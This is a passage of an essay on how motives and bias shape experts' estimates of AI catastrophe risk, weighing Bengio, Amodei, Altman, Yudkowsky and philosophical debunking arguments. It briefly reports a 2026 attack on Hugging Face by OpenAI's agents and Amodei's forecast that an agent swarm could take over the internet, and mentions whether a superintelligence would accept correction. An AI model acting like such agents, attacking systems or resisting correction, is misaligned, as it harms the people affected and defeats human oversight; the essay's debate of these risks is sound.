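Bengio thinks that researchers have psychological reasons to avoid concluding that AI might be catastrophic. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and believing this gives them the energy to work. A scientist who accepts that AI might be catastrophic has to question the value of an entire career. Bengio told TIME, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. He believes that people in this position tend to dismiss the thought or look for reassuring arguments.

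On this account, the pressure has little to do with money. It would affect an academic on a modest salary as much as a founder with shares, and perhaps more if the academic chose the work out of idealism.

Scientific habits can have a similar effect. Bengio recounts how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Good scientists avoid claims that the evidence can't yet support, but a researcher who applies that rule to safety decisions may do nothing about a 10% risk.

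Bengio also describes emotions that could push the other way. He often thinks of his grandson, who was 20 months old when Bengio wrote the essay, and cannot ignore what a catastrophe would mean for the boy. Love for a child can make a danger more vivid, though it doesn't affect how likely the danger is. But Bengio evidently doesn't want the danger to be real. He began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

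That makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation of his alarm, though he says himself that he isn't immune to bias. Having publicly changed his mind once, he might be embarrassed to change it back, and he now has colleagues and a reputation in AI safety. He asks people on both sides to look at the emotions behind their certainty, and thinks that scientific open-mindedness rules out both certainty of doom and mocking other people's fears as science fiction.

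### Moves towards optimism

No equally prominent technologist appears to have published a detailed account of moving from a high p(doom) to a low one. But people who stop worrying have less reason to write about it, and a safety researcher who does may move to an ordinary job without publishing an explanation. The lack of such accounts is therefore weaker evidence for the pessimists' arguments than it might seem.

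Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing comes close, since it is much more favorable to rapid AI development than his earlier work. But his view shifted because he changed his moral assumptions, and he didn't claim that AI had become safer.

Prakash Narayanan's history is almost the reverse. He told Shapira that he put the e/acc label on his profile in 2022 because he wanted AI to come faster and thought the movement stood for that. He removed it less than a year later, after reading Nick Land, a philosopher whose writings influenced accelerationism. He found the movement's enthusiasm for replacing humans distasteful and some of its politics fascist. He still wants AI to arrive faster and still puts his p(doom) at about zero, so his estimate of the risk doesn't appear to depend on accelerationist doctrine.

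### How technologists interpreted the events of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of that summer gave all technologists some of the same evidence, but they drew very different conclusions from it.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reprints his essay, in which he says that over the previous few months he had become convinced that AI's abilities must grow more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He defended his earlier lack of support for a pause by saying that the models of 2023 were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, as The Indian Express reports in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

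He described OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" and worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet (Zee News, *It can take over the internet*, 2026). This forecast goes well beyond what happened in July.

In the essay, Amodei is as enthusiastic about progress as in anything he had written before. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He therefore feels the harm of delay personally, but he still wants a delay. He changed his mind about how soon the danger would come and, since he had called stopping unrealistic in January, probably also about what companies could achieve together.

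Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He said the company had been discussing a slower pace for weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he had signed the 2023 letter, so he was repeating an old opinion. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors and added that the benefits of AI should spread faster and that a handful of companies must not control it.

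Many of their employees combined hope and fear in the same way. A July open letter with 1,224 signatures from staff at the leading laboratories, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, opens with the statement that AI could help create a dramatically better future. People who wanted a slowdown could disagree about why. A commenter in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* objects to giving AI's potential as the main reason, and thinks avoiding a catastrophe matters more because a slowdown would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom's 2003 paper makes a similar argument.

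Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both opposed a slowdown, and Huang called for light regulation. Texas Public Radio attributes a fear of China to the tech right. Someone who shares that fear can accept every fact about the attack and still reach the opposite conclusion to Amodei's, because they would see dangerous AI as a reason to make sure that America controls it.

Other opponents focused on the people giving the warnings. David Sacks quickly questioned Amodei's motives. After Coxon resigned, a Defense Department post read, "Americanism, not effective altruism." These replies don't address what the agents did, though they may appeal to people who already distrust Anthropic or effective altruists.

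An article in Prospect also explains the alarm by its origins, though its position is far from the tech right's. It argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now believes it. The article traces the fear of rebellious machines back through *Terminator* and a 1920 play about robots to *Frankenstein*. It calls for governments to regulate the harm AI already does, so its author could regard the security failures of 2026 as serious without believing in the risk of extinction.

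People can reasonably interpret the same event differently, but their interpretation should be consistent with how they would have reacted if it hadn't happened. An optimist who would have been reassured by a year without incidents should be at least a little worried by a year with a serious one. Likewise, a pessimist who treats the attack as evidence of danger should admit that a year without incidents would have been slightly reassuring. Someone whose p(doom) would have been the same either way can't claim that the events support it.

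### Whether the sceptics moved

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory. No published follow-up appears to have asked them for new estimates since the attack on Hugging Face, so it is unknown whether the attack changed their estimates.

Well-known sceptics outside that study changed their minds only partly. Pinker made concessions about the models and the companies in September but did not change his view of most doom scenarios. Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether an incident far more shocking than the attack could change his mind. Narayanan replied that he already expected "way, way crazier" things to happen, and that he had ruled out only the death of all humans.

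That reply isn't irrational in itself, because shocking incidents don't count against a forecast that already includes them. But Prakash Narayanan expects the events that would alarm other people, and he rules out human extinction, the one event that would prove him wrong. It is hard to see what evidence could change his mind before it was too late.

Even a sceptic who responds properly to new evidence may seem stubborn. Suppose an attack like this is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, such an attack should triple the odds of catastrophe. A sceptic who started at 1% should move to about 3%, and a pessimist who started at 25% should move to 50%. Both have given the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 47. A small change in a low estimate is therefore poor evidence of bias.

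### What the origin of a belief can show

Prospect and Sacks both explain other people's fear by its causes. Rejecting a belief as false merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about chemistry, but experiments confirmed the structure.

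A debunking argument makes a more careful claim, which is that the origin of a belief leaves it unjustified. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the general form. Applied to an investor, it looks like this:

1. The investor believes AI is safe because the belief protects the value of the investor's shares.
2. Protecting the value of shares is a process that does not track whether AI is safe.
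3. So the investor's belief is unjustified.

If someone believes AI is safe because they own shares in AI companies, it doesn't follow that AI is safe or unsafe. The argument also depends on the shares having caused the belief, which is hard to establish. Someone who thought AI was safe at 20 and bought the shares at 40 may have bought them because of the belief, in which case owning them doesn't explain why they hold it.

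Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) questions how much such arguments add. One of his examples comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that he accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, apparently because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. White suggests that much of Cohen's reason to doubt the distinction comes from disagreement, since he already knew that able philosophers at Harvard had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Learning how he came by his own view gives him less additional reason to doubt it than it seems to.

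If White is right, optimists and pessimists should give less weight to each other's salaries and more to the fact that well-informed people disagree with them. LeCun and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work in the same field, disagree about AI risk. That disagreement gives each of them a reason to be less certain, whether or not anyone raises the question of money.

Katia Vavova offers a more precise test in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018). People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. So neither an investor who believes AI is safe nor a safety researcher who believes it is dangerous can use that belief to dismiss a charge of bias.

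The test also limits debunking arguments. Every estimate of AI risk has some cause, perhaps a teacher, a favourite novel or a cheerful childhood. If having a cause were enough to discredit a belief, every belief would be discredited. A cause counts against a belief only if there is evidence that it leads people into error. There is some evidence that a financial or professional stake does, because students in the lawsuit experiment made different predictions after being randomly assigned to different sides. There is much less evidence that reading science fiction makes people overestimate the risk of extinction, so Prospect's history of robot stories is a weaker debunking argument.

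Miriam Schoenfield offers believers another defence in *Permission to Believe* (2014). She argues that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one reasonable opinion, so a person who learns that upbringing led them to one of those opinions need not give it up. This may well apply to p(doom), where the evidence is so thin that 5% and 20% could both be reasonable. The defence would cover both 0% and 99% only if the evidence permitted a very wide range of opinions.

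### An investor and a safety researcher

People mostly hear other people's estimates as testimony, so they need to know how much to trust it. That depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give a warning if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose a listener initially sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, then hears from one of three people. The probabilities that each gives a warning are invented.

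| Speaker | Warns if AI is dangerous | Warns if AI is safe | Listener's p(doom) after reassurance | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in AI | 10% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| Safety researcher | 90% | 80% | 11% | 22% |
| Expert with no stake | 70% | 10% | 8% | 64% |

The investor's reassurance and the researcher's warning barely change the listener's mind, because each would probably have said the same thing whether or not AI was dangerous. A warning from the investor or reassurance from the researcher would be much more informative. The table also shows the limit of debunking. An investor's claim that AI is safe is a poor reason to think it safe, but it is no reason for the listener to raise their p(doom). Likewise, a safety researcher's alarm is no reason to lower it.

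This gives some weight to Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, because both men were criticising the work that had made them famous. Amodei's case is harder to judge. A slower pace could cost Anthropic money, but it could also help a leading company keep its position. He has also asked for exemptions from competition law so that rival laboratories can coordinate. Altman told Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to take OpenAI public, given everything happening with safety. Delaying a listing looks costly, but a company might also do it to wait until investors were calmer.

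The letter's 1,224 signatures are not 1,224 independent pieces of evidence, because the signatories work at a few companies, share much of their information and talk to each other. But they have reason to want their employers to grow, so their support for being able to slow down is more surprising and more informative than the same support from 1,224 safety campaigners would be.

### When the motive stops mattering

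A person's motive for believing something matters only while others have to take their word for it. Anyone can find the gap in Yudkowsky's 1997 argument by examining the argument, without knowing that he was a teenager who badly wanted its conclusion to be true. He now thinks he would have found the gap if he had examined his own position as strictly as he examined objections. Instead, he asked whether he was allowed to believe ideas he liked and whether he was forced to believe ideas he disliked.

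The same goes for Yudkowsky's present views. A reader of his 2008 posts asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. It was a fair question, because someone who was once sure of the opposite has an independent reason to be modest, and Yudkowsky seems as certain now as he was before he changed sides. That history is a reason to discount his 99.5% estimate, but it has no bearing on whether an AI can be intelligent without being good, which readers can work out for themselves.

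Some claims about the events of 2026 are also easy to assess without trusting the people who make them. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI confirmed it against its own commercial interest, so readers don't have to trust a safety campaigner to believe it happened. Amodei's forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet depends much more on his judgement. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic falls between these, because an outside body made it but readers can't check all the data.

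Most estimates of p(doom) are more like Amodei's forecast than like the attack, because no experiment settles them. An investor's shares and a researcher's career therefore still matter when deciding how much to defer to them. This would change if engineers found a way to read an AI's goals and outsiders could repeat the test. If the test showed that a superintelligence would accept correction, the result would be just as reassuring if the person reporting it owned half the company.
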